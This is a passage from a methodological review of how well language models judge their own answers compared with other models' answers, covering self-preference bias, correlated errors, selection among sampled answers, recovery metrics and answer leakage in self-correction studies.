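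So hiding the candidate from the judge doesn't fix the problem. A narrower check in the same study worked somewhat better. The model named a visible feature that would distinguish the candidate from a rival answer, then looked for that feature without being told which answer it supported. This withdrew 23.9% of the wrongful acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

Using a different model reduces the overlap but doesn't make the failures independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites an analysis of more than 350 models which found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both failed a question chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the "independent" row probably describes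 few pairs of current models.

### Shared mistakes, familiar style and known authorship

A judge may also accept its own answers more readily because it favours their style, or because it knows or guesses that it wrote them. All three causes raise the acceptance of a model's own wrong answers, so a simple comparison of own and other answers can't tell them apart. Each needs a test that changes one thing:

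| Possible cause | What the researcher changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The judge makes the same mistake | Whether the wrong answer is the one that the judge reaches by itself | Author and style |
| The judge favours a familiar style | The wording, by having another model rewrite the answer | Reasoning and final answer |
| The judge favours answers that it believes are its own | A label that names the author | The whole text |

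For the first test, the researcher could sample many answers to 47 × 86 from one model and have the same model judge a common mistake, such as 3,942, and a rare one, such as 4,142. If it accepts the common mistake more often, authorship cannot be the reason, because the model wrote both. For the second test, the researcher needs to check that the rewriting model has not corrected the error. Rewriting may also remove the cues by which a model recognises its own text, so a drop in acceptance could come from either style or recognition. To help separate the two, the researcher could show the judge the rewritten text once under its own name and once under another model's.

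An explanation to consider before these three is that the judge is guessing on questions it finds hard. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 models and nine datasets. They began with cases in which a judge compares its own answer with a better one. A judge that can't tell the two apart will choose its own answer half the time, which looks like 50% undeserved self-preference. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer, also worse than the alternative, and measured how often the judge chose it. Only the difference between the two rates can reflect the judge's preference for its own work.

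The replacement accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. The correction also changed how self-preference varies with model size. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, where three other models decided by majority which answer was better:

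| Model size (parameters) | Preference for own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model chooses its own worse answers at almost exactly the rate expected from random choice. The uncorrected measure therefore gives it the strongest self-preference, although its excess after correction is zero. Larger models choose their own worse answers less often, but their excess rises to almost 12 points.

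What remains after the correction could still come from any of the three causes in the earlier table. Roytburg and colleagues matched the two answers by which side deserved to win, not by what they said. A judge's own wrong answer is more likely than another model's to contain a mistake the judge would make, so the 12 points may partly reflect shared mistakes and can't be treated as a measure of vanity. The three models that decided which answer was better may also have made mistakes.

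### Why self-judging looks worse for strong models

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of self-verification and cross-verification. They tested 37 models from seven families, counting base models and their post-trained versions as separate families. (Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.) The nine benchmarks range from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to school mathematics, common sense and graduate science. Each model judged its own answers, answers by other members of its family, and answers by other families. The prompt described every candidate as a student's answer, so authorship could affect a judgement only if the model recognised its own text.

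Models that solved problems more accurately wrongly accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and of wrong answers from models in the same family. They accepted a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. The verifier gain was smallest for self-verification, somewhat larger within a family, and largest across families. Strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from self-verification.

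Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. They may be right, but the first comparison would look much the same without this bias. When models judge their own answers, a stronger judge is also a stronger generator, whose errors are harder for any judge to catch. Stronger judges face nearly the same generators when they judge other families' answers. Models should therefore accept more of their own wrong answers as their accuracy rises, even if they treat all models' answers alike.

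A second difficulty is that the verifier gain can't exceed the generator's error rate. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them, adds 25 points to a generator that is right half the time, but only 6 points to one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model therefore has less room for a gain when it judges its own answers than when it judges a weaker model's.

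A third reason for the small gains is that some models check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Suppose a model's first drafts are right 60% of the time, and it catches and repairs half of its mistakes before answering. Its generation accuracy is then 80%. The remaining errors are the ones that its own checking missed, so as a judge it may reject hardly any of them. Its checking now counts towards its generation score instead of its judging score, so the measured gap shrinks even though the model is no worse at checking.

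All this affects the finding on post-training. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also raised false acceptance and lowered the gain in self-verification, but increased the gain across families, especially for Qwen3. In self-verification, however, post-training changes both the judge and the candidates, which become much better. The comparison across families is less confounded, but the candidates still differ, because a post-trained judge's "other families" include its weak base models, while a base judge's include the strong post-trained ones.

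Their analysis of similarity gives better evidence that resemblance matters. They measured how similar pairs of different models' solutions were, and found that judges accepted more wrong answers from generators similar to them. In one version, they measured similarity by the probability the judge assigned to the generator's text, and subtracted each generator's average over all the judges. This largely removes differences in how strong or predictable the generators are, and false acceptance still rose with similarity. It doesn't remove differences between judges, so lenient judges that assign high probability to most text could account for some of the trend.

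### A difference between own and other answers is not yet a self effect

Hard2Verify shows the same difficulty with newer models judging competition proofs. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge every step of their own and one another's solutions. Gemini accepted 92.86% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.09% of those in GPT-5's. It also rejected a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in GPT-5's or Claude's.

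Gemini's errors seem to be hard to catch whichever model is judging, so these results may not mean that Gemini judges its own solutions more leniently. GPT-5 also rejected the fewest errors when judging Gemini's solutions, which it had not written. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch for all three judges, including Claude.

A small invented example shows how to take the two effects apart. The entries are rejection rates for wrong answers:

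| | Model A's errors | Model B's errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Judge B | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 45% | 60% | |

Judge A's rejection rate is 20 percentage points lower for its own errors than for B's, which would make it appear strongly biased, while judge B's is 10 points higher for its own errors than for A's, which would make it appear self-critical. But A's errors are harder to reject, with a rejection rate 15 points lower on average across the two judges. After allowing for this, each judge rejects its own errors 5 points less often than expected. Averaging over the judges gives the same difference, since they reject 50% of their own errors and 55% of each other's.

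The acceptance rates in Hard2Verify suggest a self effect more strongly than the rejection rates do, because GPT-5, like Gemini, accepted its own correct steps more readily than the other model's, though by a smaller margin. If the difference came only from the generators, both judges would accept the same model's steps more readily. But a preference for one's own work is not the only explanation. GPT-5 completed more of the proofs than Gemini did, so some of its correct steps may belong to solutions that Gemini could neither find nor confirm, while a model that has found a valid step itself will tend to agree with it later.

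Pandit and colleagues also tested judging against generation directly, by comparing the share of steps in each of a model's own solutions that it judged correctly with the share it had written correctly. The share judged correctly was higher on nearly all problems. A bias toward accepting steps can't produce this result alone, because the two shares would be equal for a judge that accepts every step. In their own solutions, the models flagged more wrong steps than correct ones, even if they were worse at catching their own errors than someone else's.

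### When models reject their own weak answers

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks much more favourable to self-judging. It tests how well models can write from the viewpoint of a given English-language context between 1831 and 1930. One question asks for a reply that could have appeared in a religious periodical of 1903. The correct answers come from 187 historical texts, and two Claude models scored the answers that other models wrote.

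Underwood and colleagues paired each model's answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1 with the authentic answers, then had the same model choose the better answer in each pair. Every reasoning model did better than chance, with accuracies from 71% to 84%. Underwood and colleagues contrast this with West and colleagues' claim that models generate better than they understand. They suggest that reasoning may have changed the balance between the two abilities, or that historical imitation is unusually easy to criticise.

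Picking from a pair is easier than judging one answer alone, so the figures must be converted before they can be compared with binary verdicts. Under the equal-spread assumption of signal detection theory, 71% and 84% in a two-way choice correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 65% and 76% for a neutral judge, both still above chance.

Choosing only low-scored answers makes the model's generation score on those questions close to zero, so any judging score will look good by comparison. The model's overall generation score is not a fair comparison either, because it also covers easier questions. Having the model answer each selected question again would give a fair generation score.

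The selection can also remove the errors that are hardest to detect. Suppose 70 of 100 inadequate answers have obvious faults and 30 have subtle ones. The scoring model marks down 90% of the answers with obvious faults and 20% of those with subtle faults, so 69 answers are selected for the test. If the tested model prefers the authentic text 85% of the time when the fault is obvious and 55% when it is subtle, it scores 82% on the selected answers but would score 76% on all 100. The effect is largest when the scorer and the tested model miss the same faults, and correlated errors make that likely.

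Scoring errors can bias the result in the opposite direction. If the scorer marks down a good answer, there is no reason for the model that wrote it to prefer the authentic text. This probably happened at times, because the hardest questions call for fine judgments. When people ranked 90 pairs of answers to such questions, two readers agreed on only two-thirds of them, though the sample deliberately over-represented difficult pairs. The cut-off is also partly a convention, because the researchers set the scale on these questions so that an average authentic answer scores 0.9. Without that adjustment, it would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65.

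A judge could also succeed by recognizing the human passage from its style, without knowing much about 1903. A person who lived in the period wrote one option, and a language model wrote the other. A classifier that the researchers trained could tell such texts apart 88% of the time, and frontier models also did this well in informal trials. Sounding like a machine is partly a fault on this benchmark, so style is a partly legitimate clue. But it would not help a model find an error in its own proof. Pairing a model's weak answer with another model's highly scored answer would remove most of this clue.

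The result is also compatible with all of Lu and colleagues' findings. Nobody had other models judge the same weak answers, so a model that rejected 80% of its own might have rejected 90% of another model's. *Chronologic* shows that reasoning models can often recognise their own poor answers when they see a better one alongside, but it doesn't measure whether having written the answers makes this harder.

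### Does a second model find different errors?

Song (not the Song who led *Mind the Gap*) compares a model's reviews of its own longer documents with other models' reviews of them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Opus itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed them in 900 sessions altogether. The most useful baseline is Opus in a fresh session, without the conversation in which it wrote the document, because it separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing only the context.

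| Reviewer in a fresh session | F1, document only | F1, document and original request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

Opus scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh session, so the fresh session made little difference. None of the other models' scores differed significantly from 28.6%. For GPT-5.4, the *p*-value after correction for multiple tests was 1.00. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 and Opus are equally good reviewers, since a difference of a few points could easily go undetected with 30 documents, and Song did not test for equivalence.

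The reviewers found partly different errors. In one run, Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. That difference was significant, but the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Its advantage over two Opus reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

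Even in the mixed pair, the two models missed more of the same errors than they would have if their misses were independent. They both missed 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 expected at these detection rates. Some errors seem to be hard for both models, which could be because the models share a weakness or because those errors are simply obscure.

The main obstacle to using this study as a test of self-judging is that Opus planted the errors on purpose, rather than making them while trying to be right. The mechanism described at the start of this section, in which a model repeats its own error, therefore has little chance to operate. A fair test would use errors that Opus made unprompted. Song also acknowledges practical weaknesses in the measurements. The Opus reviews can't be checked because there is no raw output to compare them with, and the program that matched findings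 to planted errors may have undercounted the errors found by English reviews, because the error descriptions were in Korean.

### Estimating the self effect from a full grid

The way to separate a self effect from the strengths of the judge and the generator is to have every model judge every model's answers. The invented two-by-two table is the smallest version. For a larger grid, a researcher can fit

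$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{accept})=\mu+a_j+b_g+c_j\,[\,j=g\,],$$

separately for wrong and correct candidates. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $a_j$ is the leniency of judge $j$, and $b_g$ is how convincing generator $g$'s answers are to judges in general. The bracket is 1 when a model judges itself and 0 otherwise, so $c_j$ is the extra acceptance that judge $j$ gives its own answers. With two models, the grid gives only one self effect for both. Three models are enough to estimate one for each judge, though more give a steadier baseline. Pairs from the same family need a separate term, or their shared habits will make the baseline too lenient and hide part of the self effect.

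*Verification Mirage* ran a grid of this kind, with six judges and fixed sets of wrong answers from the same six models. Every judge worked in a fresh context and did not know who had written the answers. All six showed a self effect, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' comparable wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

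This is strong evidence that self-judging is more lenient than cross-judging in that setting. It doesn't show that models favour their own work, because the choice of problems can produce the same ratio. Suppose two models each fail 30 out of 100 problems, 15 of which are the same. Both accept 80% of wrong answers when they can't solve the problem and 20% when they can, whoever wrote the answer. Each model then accepts 80% of its own wrong answers, because they all come from problems it failed, but only 50% of the other's, because it can solve half of those problems. The odds ratio for accepting its own wrong answers rather than the other's is 4, and subtracting judge and generator averages doesn't change it.

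On the 15 problems that both models failed, each model accepts 80% of its own answers and 80% of the other's, so the self effect disappears. For each problem, the grid should therefore use either a wrong answer from every model in the comparison or a correct answer from every one. Zhou and colleagues took a similar precaution when they measured how generator strength affects rejection. Matching wrong answers selects harder problems, so the researcher should report the size of the matched set with the result. If an effect remains, the researcher can add a term for whether the candidate matches the judge's own fresh answer. This term absorbs the part of the effect due to shared error, and rewriting and relabelling can then divide up the rest.

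Whether a judge seems to favor its own answer can also depend on whether we look at scores or rankings. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), one judge gave its own answer 0.75 points less than the other judges gave it, yet ranked it above 93.7% of its competitors. It may be a strict judge with a good answer. Another judge inflated its own scores the second most, but ranked its answer above only 30.2% of competitors because the answer was weak. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for answer quality by comparing a judge's score for its own answer with an independent judgment of the same answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression that also allows for systematic differences between judges, as the $a_j$ term above does.

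When a model will filter its own answers, the self effect is part of the real result and should stay in the measured gap. A ranking of models as judges of other systems' work should exclude self-judgments from the average, because they make the models with the strongest self effects look less skilled.

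## Selecting among a model's own samples

Jiang and colleagues compared the answer a model picks from its own samples with one drawn at random. If the model works out 47 × 86 four times and writes 4,042 twice and 3,942 twice, a random draw is right half the time. The chance level for the judge is therefore the model's generation accuracy. A weakness of this design is that the judge has nothing to choose between in many pools, which makes any difference look small.

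### Fourteen models on four benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues tested fourteen models, all now old: Phi-3-mini, ten models from the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 problems), TriviaQA (17,944 questions), TruthfulQA (817 questions) and MT-Bench (160 requests, for which GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10). Each model wrote four answers at a temperature of 0.7, which allows moderate randomness. It then gave the number of the answer it judged best, at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness.

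For each model and benchmark, a one-sided test asked whether the selected answers were better than the random ones. These are some of the results:

| Model | Benchmark | Random answer | Selected answer | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | TriviaQA | 37.1% | 20.2% | −16.9 | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | GSM8K | 28.3% | 22.8% | −5.5 | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.3% | +0.7 | 0.39 |
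| LLaMA-2 70B | GSM8K | 44.0% | 46.2% | +2.2 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 69.2% | +2.1 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | TriviaQA | 53.2% | 56.4% | +3.2 | below 0.01 |

Jiang and colleagues report no significant advantage for selection in 54 of 56 comparisons. Their results table has only 55 comparisons, because they did not test GPT-4-turbo on the benchmark that GPT-4 graded. The two exceptions are the last two rows above. Of the 55 differences, 28 are positive, 25 are negative and two are zero.

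The largest drop comes mostly from a failure to follow the format. LLaMA-2 7B gave no usable choice on 25.8% of the TriviaQA questions, and the scoring rule usually gave those questions a zero. Replacing the unusable choices with random picks would add as many as 10 points, if they were spread evenly over the questions. When the model had to copy out its chosen answer instead of giving a number, it scored 29.3%, with 28.0% of choices unusable. The same correction could close the gap completely there. Without this model, the average difference on TriviaQA is +0.2 points instead of −1.0.

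Rewording the prompt helped no more than adding worked examples. Jiang and colleagues tried other wordings with LLaMA-2 13B Chat on GSM8K, and its selection score stayed near 22%. They also had two LLaMA-2 Chat models score each candidate separately. On GSM8K, the 7B model reached 17.5% and the 70B model 37.9%, compared with 17.6% and 36.6% when given all four candidates together. All these scores are below the models' generation accuracy.

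Making the wrong answers easier to reject increased the gap between selection and generation accuracy. When the researchers replaced the wrong TriviaQA candidates with correct answers to other questions, selection beat generation by a wide margin. On GSM8K, multiplying or dividing the wrong answers by 100 raised the gap for every model. The models could therefore use the selection format well enough to reject an obvious error, so misunderstanding the task does not fully explain the small gaps on natural errors.

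Two models from Google's FLAN family were exceptions. Selection raised Flan-T5-XXL's score by 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, and Flan-UL2's by 4.2 and 4.8. Most language models learn by predicting the next word, but these two learned partly by filling in missing or corrupted text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training may favour generation over judging, but warn that the models also differ in training data and other details. Two models are too few to separate these causes.

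### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Jiang and colleagues took "no advantage" as their null hypothesis. A null hypothesis is rejected only when there is strong evidence against it, so small or noisy experiments favour their conclusion. LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K with a *p*-value of 0.12. This implies a 95% interval of about −1.5 to +5.9 points, so the result is compatible with both no advantage and a gain of almost 6 points.

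The pattern across models gives some evidence that selection has a small advantage. Jiang and colleagues note in general terms that selection did better for four of the strongest models (the two LLaMA-3 70B models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo), where it was ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 2,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked out these models after seeing the results. The two LLaMA-3 70B models also have identical scores on TriviaQA, which may be a copying error.

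The TriviaQA *p*-values look too large for the number of questions. Both LLaMA-3 70B models gained 1.1 points, or about 197 more correct answers out of 17,944. The paper uses McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which exactly one of the two picks is right. If there were 3,600 such questions, a fifth of the total, the *p*-value would be about 0.0005, but the paper reports 0.09 and 0.11. The tests may have covered only some of the questions. If the gains hold for all 17,944, they are statistically significant.

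The two significant results do not show that selection helps, because about three of the 55 tests would come out significant at the 5% level by chance even if it never did. To show that a model has no meaningful advantage, a researcher has to decide beforehand how small a gain would be negligible, say 1 point, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold.

### Pools with nothing to choose

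If all the answers in a pool are correct, every judge succeeds, and if all are wrong, every judge fails. Only mixed pools can make the selection score $S$ differ from the generation accuracy $G$. Let $M$ be the share of pools that are mixed, $r$ the average share of correct answers in those pools, and $q$ the share of them in which the judge picks a correct answer. The pools with only correct or only wrong answers contribute equally to both scores and cancel, which leaves

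$$S-G=M\,(q-r).$$

Suppose 20% of pools are mixed and half the answers in them are correct. A judge that picks a correct answer in 75% of the mixed pools beats random choice by 25 points on those pools, but by only 5 points on the whole benchmark. A perfect judge would beat random choice by 10 points on the whole benchmark.

Models with the same generation accuracy can differ in how many of their pools are mixed, meaning they contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and write four answers to each problem. The first has a 70% chance on every problem, so about 75% of its pools are mixed, and a perfect judge would raise its accuracy by 29 points. The second always solves 65% of the problems, never solves 25%, and has an even chance on the other 10%. Only about 9% of its pools are mixed, and a perfect judge would raise its accuracy by 4 points. The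 same judging skill can therefore produce a large gap for the first model and almost none for the second, because the second model's answers are more consistent.

Jiang and colleagues do not report the share of mixed pools, so the size of their gaps is hard to interpret. Suppose 5% of GPT-4-turbo's pools on GSM8K were mixed, and half the answers in those pools were correct. Its gain of 0.7 points would then mean it picked correctly in 64% of them. The FLAN models' larger gains could reflect more varied answers rather than better judging.

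Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, measured the dilution. A Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond five times under each of three random seeds, giving 594 pools of five answers. In 520 pools, or 87.5%, all five answers were the same letter. In only 18 pools, or 3.0%, the first answer was wrong but another was right. When a model from the same family chose among the answers, it corrected 5 of those 18 but replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 15 other pools. Compared with always taking the first answer, accuracy fell by 1.7 points over all pools but by 13.5 points over the 74 pools with differing answers, which shows that dilution can hide harm as well as benefit.

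### Where headroom starts

*Headroom* is the improvement that a perfect judge could achieve by picking a correct answer whenever the pool contains one. The usual starting point is the accuracy of a single answer. A judge's recovery is the share of this headroom that it turns into correct picks. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, define it as

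$$\text{recovery}=\frac{S-G}{\text{Pass@}k-G},$$

where Pass@$k$ is the perfect judge's score with $k$ answers. A perfect judge gains $M(1-r)$, so recovery also equals $(q-r)/(1-r)$. The share of mixed pools cancels out, and recovery is the judge's accuracy on mixed pools, rescaled so that random choice gets 0 and perfect choice gets 100%. In the example with a gain of 5 points out of a possible 10, it is 50%.

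The choice of baseline can reverse a study's main conclusion. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a 2026 workshop paper, Jain (not the Jain who wrote *Beyond Consensus*) had models answer 86 AIME problems eight times each and choose among their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but selected a correct one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of its headroom and calls the shortfall a "self-verification cliff".

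If Jain's headroom starts at single-answer accuracy, as in the formula above, the three published figures imply that this accuracy was about 34.7%. This is arithmetic and not a figure that Jain reports. It would make the result look like this:

| Score | Value | Selection compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer (inferred) | 34.7% | +7.2 points |
| Selected answer | 41.9% | – |
| Perfect choice from eight answers | 54.7% | −12.8 points |

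Jiang and colleagues compare the answer a model selects with one of its answers picked at random, and by that measure GPT-5.4-mini judges better than it generates by about 7 points. Jain's title describes generation as outpacing selection because Jain counts generation as successful if any of eight attempts is right. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the comparison with one random answer gives generation and judging the same number of attempts.

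The two papers' findings about stronger models are compatible. Jiang and colleagues find that selection's advantage over a single answer tends to grow with model strength, and Jain finds that its shortfall from perfect choice is larger for the stronger generator. Suppose a weaker model scores 35% with a single answer, 42% with selection and 55% with perfect choice, and a stronger one scores 40%, 50% and 70%. The advantage then grows from 7 points to 10 and the shortfall from 13 to 20. Jain's trend rests on only two models, and the second, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43% of its headroom, a larger share than GPT-5.4-mini did. The problem set is also small, so the reported effects of using another model as the judge, +3.5 and −2.3 points, amount to only three and two problems.

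Recovery can be much higher with a more elaborate selector. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano attempt 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. Their selector filtered the repairs with critics, then compared the survivors in pairs. It reached 76.4%, which is 9.4 points above a single attempt and 2.6 points below a perfect selector, for a recovery of 78.3%.

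They also showed that recovery depends on the information the judge is given. With a fixed set of repairs by a Qwen model, giving the judge the surrounding code raised its score from 67.0% to 69.6% and its recovery from 24% to 40%. Since the repairs were the same, the improvement must have come from selection.

Some headroom comes only from luck. A model that guesses on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, but eight independent guesses will include the right letter 90% of the time, which creates 65 points of headroom without any knowledge of the subject. *Oracle headroom without signal* (2026) makes the same point about heart-rate estimation, where the error of the closest of $K$ candidate estimates falls roughly in proportion to $1/K$ even when the candidates contain no information about the true rate. Luck matters much less on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0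 to 999.

### Counting answers and judging them

A judge that sees the whole pool can often beat random choice by picking the most common answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats this majority vote as a form of verification and finds a positive gap on three test sets. The vote provides useful information, but a judge can take it by counting answers, without being able to tell whether any of them is correct.

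The size of this effect depends on how a model's mistakes are distributed. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem and writes four answers. If its wrong answers are all different, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 86% of the time. If it always makes the same mistake on a given problem, the vote is right only 65% of the time. A judge that picks a correct answer 80% of the time would beat random choice by 20 points in both cases, but it would be 6 points worse than the vote in the first case and 15 points better in the second.

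Selectors have had mixed results against majority vote. On hard problems from MATH, Hu found that two language models used as selectors scored 3.2 and 1.9 points below majority vote. On other difficult MATH problems, the selector that Sunkaraneni and colleagues built raised accuracy from majority vote's 48.8% to 71.2%. Always choosing a correct answer when the pool contained one would have given 75.0%. The two studies used different models, pools and selection procedures, so their results don't show which of these matters most.

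Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that the judging procedure matters partly because separate scores often tie. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, comparing answers in pairs recovered about 77–80% of the headroom with pools of two, four and eight answers. When critics judged each answer separately, the share of pools with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93% as the pools grew, and recovery fell. *V1* (2026) also reports that paired comparisons increased the share of problems solved by up to 10%. A judge may therefore select badly because its scores are too coarse, even if it can tell the answers apart by comparing them directly.

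### Filtering the whole set of samples

Song and colleagues measure the same kind of gain without requiring the judge to pick a single winner. Let $f(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\hat u(x,y)$ the judge's rating of that answer. A weight function $w$ turns ratings into weights, which change the probabilities to

$$f_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;f(y\mid x)\,w\big(\hat u(x,y)\big).$$

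The gap is the expected accuracy under $f_w$ minus the expected accuracy under $f$. If $w$ is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, $f_w$ keeps only the accepted answers. In the paper's example, three of five answers to a question are correct. The judge accepts three answers, two of them correct, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. A question whose answers are all correct or all wrong has a gap of zero, so dilution affects this measure too.

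They also define a *relative gap*, which divides each question's gain by the distance from its original accuracy to 100%. For the question in the illustration, this is 6.7/40, or about 17%. Unlike recovery, the relative gap counts questions that the model never solves as room for improvement, although no judge could raise accuracy on them.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On school and competition mathematics, medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before rating an answer. The relative gap rose steadily with training compute for at least some rating methods, while the absolute gap did not. They report gaps of zero or less for three of the smallest models with nearly all methods. But in their comparison of different generators and judges, two of these models had gaps of 0.25 to 3.4 points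 when judging their own answers.

Jiang and colleagues tested three of the same base models on GSM8K, so the two designs can be compared directly. The figures are gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Pick one of four answers (Jiang) | Filter by the probability of "Correct" (Song) | Filter by a score from 1 to 10 (Song) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.0 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
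| LLaMA-2 70B | +2.2 | +4.9 | +3.4 |

The gap grows with model size in every column, but whether it is positive or negative for the smallest model depends on the method. Filtering avoids the unusable choices that lowered some of the selection scores. Song and colleagues also reported results at the thresholds that worked best, which probably raises their gaps slightly. The papers reach different conclusions partly for these reasons and partly because one tests whether each gain is statistically significant, while the other looks for a trend across models.

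The gap also varied with the task. On Natural Questions, a factual question set, Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of questions correctly, but every gap was below 1 point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it. This need not conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding of an advantage in verifying facts, because a model already rates its own wrong answers as plausible. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the smaller models gained nothing.

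Repeated training on filtered answers brought the gap on GSM8K close to zero within two or three rounds. The model's answers also became less varied, and the chance of finding a correct one in a large sample fell. The shrinking gap doesn't show that the model became worse at judging, because it had less varied answers to choose between. The same problem affects any comparison of selection scores before and after training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that improving a model's generation does not bring a matching improvement in self-verification. To test such a claim by selection, a researcher would have the model judge the same fixed pools of answers before and after training.

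### Reporting a selection result

The generation score should be the average accuracy of all the answers in the pool, not of one random draw. With 1,319 problems, if 20% of the pools contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, drawing one answer per problem adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, almost as large as GPT-4-turbo's entire gain on GSM8K. Averaging removes this error and adds no work, because the researcher has to grade the answers anyway.

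Alongside the overall gap, a report should give the share of mixed pools, the average share of correct answers in them, and the judge's accuracy on them. The share of mixed pools depends on the number of samples, so it is not enough alone. If a model has a 95% chance of solving every problem, about 19% of its pools of four are mixed, but nearly all of its pools of 128 are. A perfect judge would raise accuracy by 5 points in both cases. The average number of different answers per pool shows how varied the judge's options were.

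Researchers should also compare the judge's score with three baselines from the same pools. Random choice shows whether the judge's selection helps at all, and majority vote shows whether it does better than picking the most common answer. Perfect choice, which picks a correct answer whenever the pool contains one, gives the highest score any judge could reach. Majority vote may not be possible for answers that cannot be grouped automatically, such as proofs. Researchers should fix the tie-breaking rule in advance, since ties are common in small pools.

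Hu divides the net gain into corrections and harms, which helps explain why a judge succeeds or fails. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a same-family selector corrected 199 of the 339 wrong first answers that had a correct alternative and spoiled 98 of the 2,089 correct ones. This was a net gain of 3.5 points, while a perfect judge would have gained 11.7. On GPQA-Diamond, the selector spoiled a similar share of correct first answers (5.3%, compared with 4.7% on LiveCodeBench), but only 18 wrong answers could be corrected, and the result was a net loss of 10 answers. Recovery, the net change divided by the number of possible corrections, is a poor summary here because a handful of questions could greatly change the resulting figure of −56%.

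## When the correct answer leaks into self-correction tests

In self-correction, the model reviews its answer and may write a new one, whereas a selector has to choose an existing answer. Researchers often treat a rise in accuracy after the review as evidence that the model can recognise mistakes it could not avoid making. That inference fails if the reference answer helped steer the review, because researchers are then crediting the model with judgments that came from the answer key.

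### Where the answer can enter

A self-correction loop has four steps. The model answers the question, criticises its answer, writes a revised answer, and then stops or goes round again. Suppose the question is 47 × 86 and the model's first answer is 3,942. The reference answer, 4,042, can affect the result in at least five places:

| Place | How the reference answer gets in |
|---|---|
| Choosing which answers to revise | The researcher sends back 3,942 but leaves every 4,042 alone |
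| Writing the feedback | A program compares the answer with 4,042 and tells the model that it is wrong, or that it is 100 too low |
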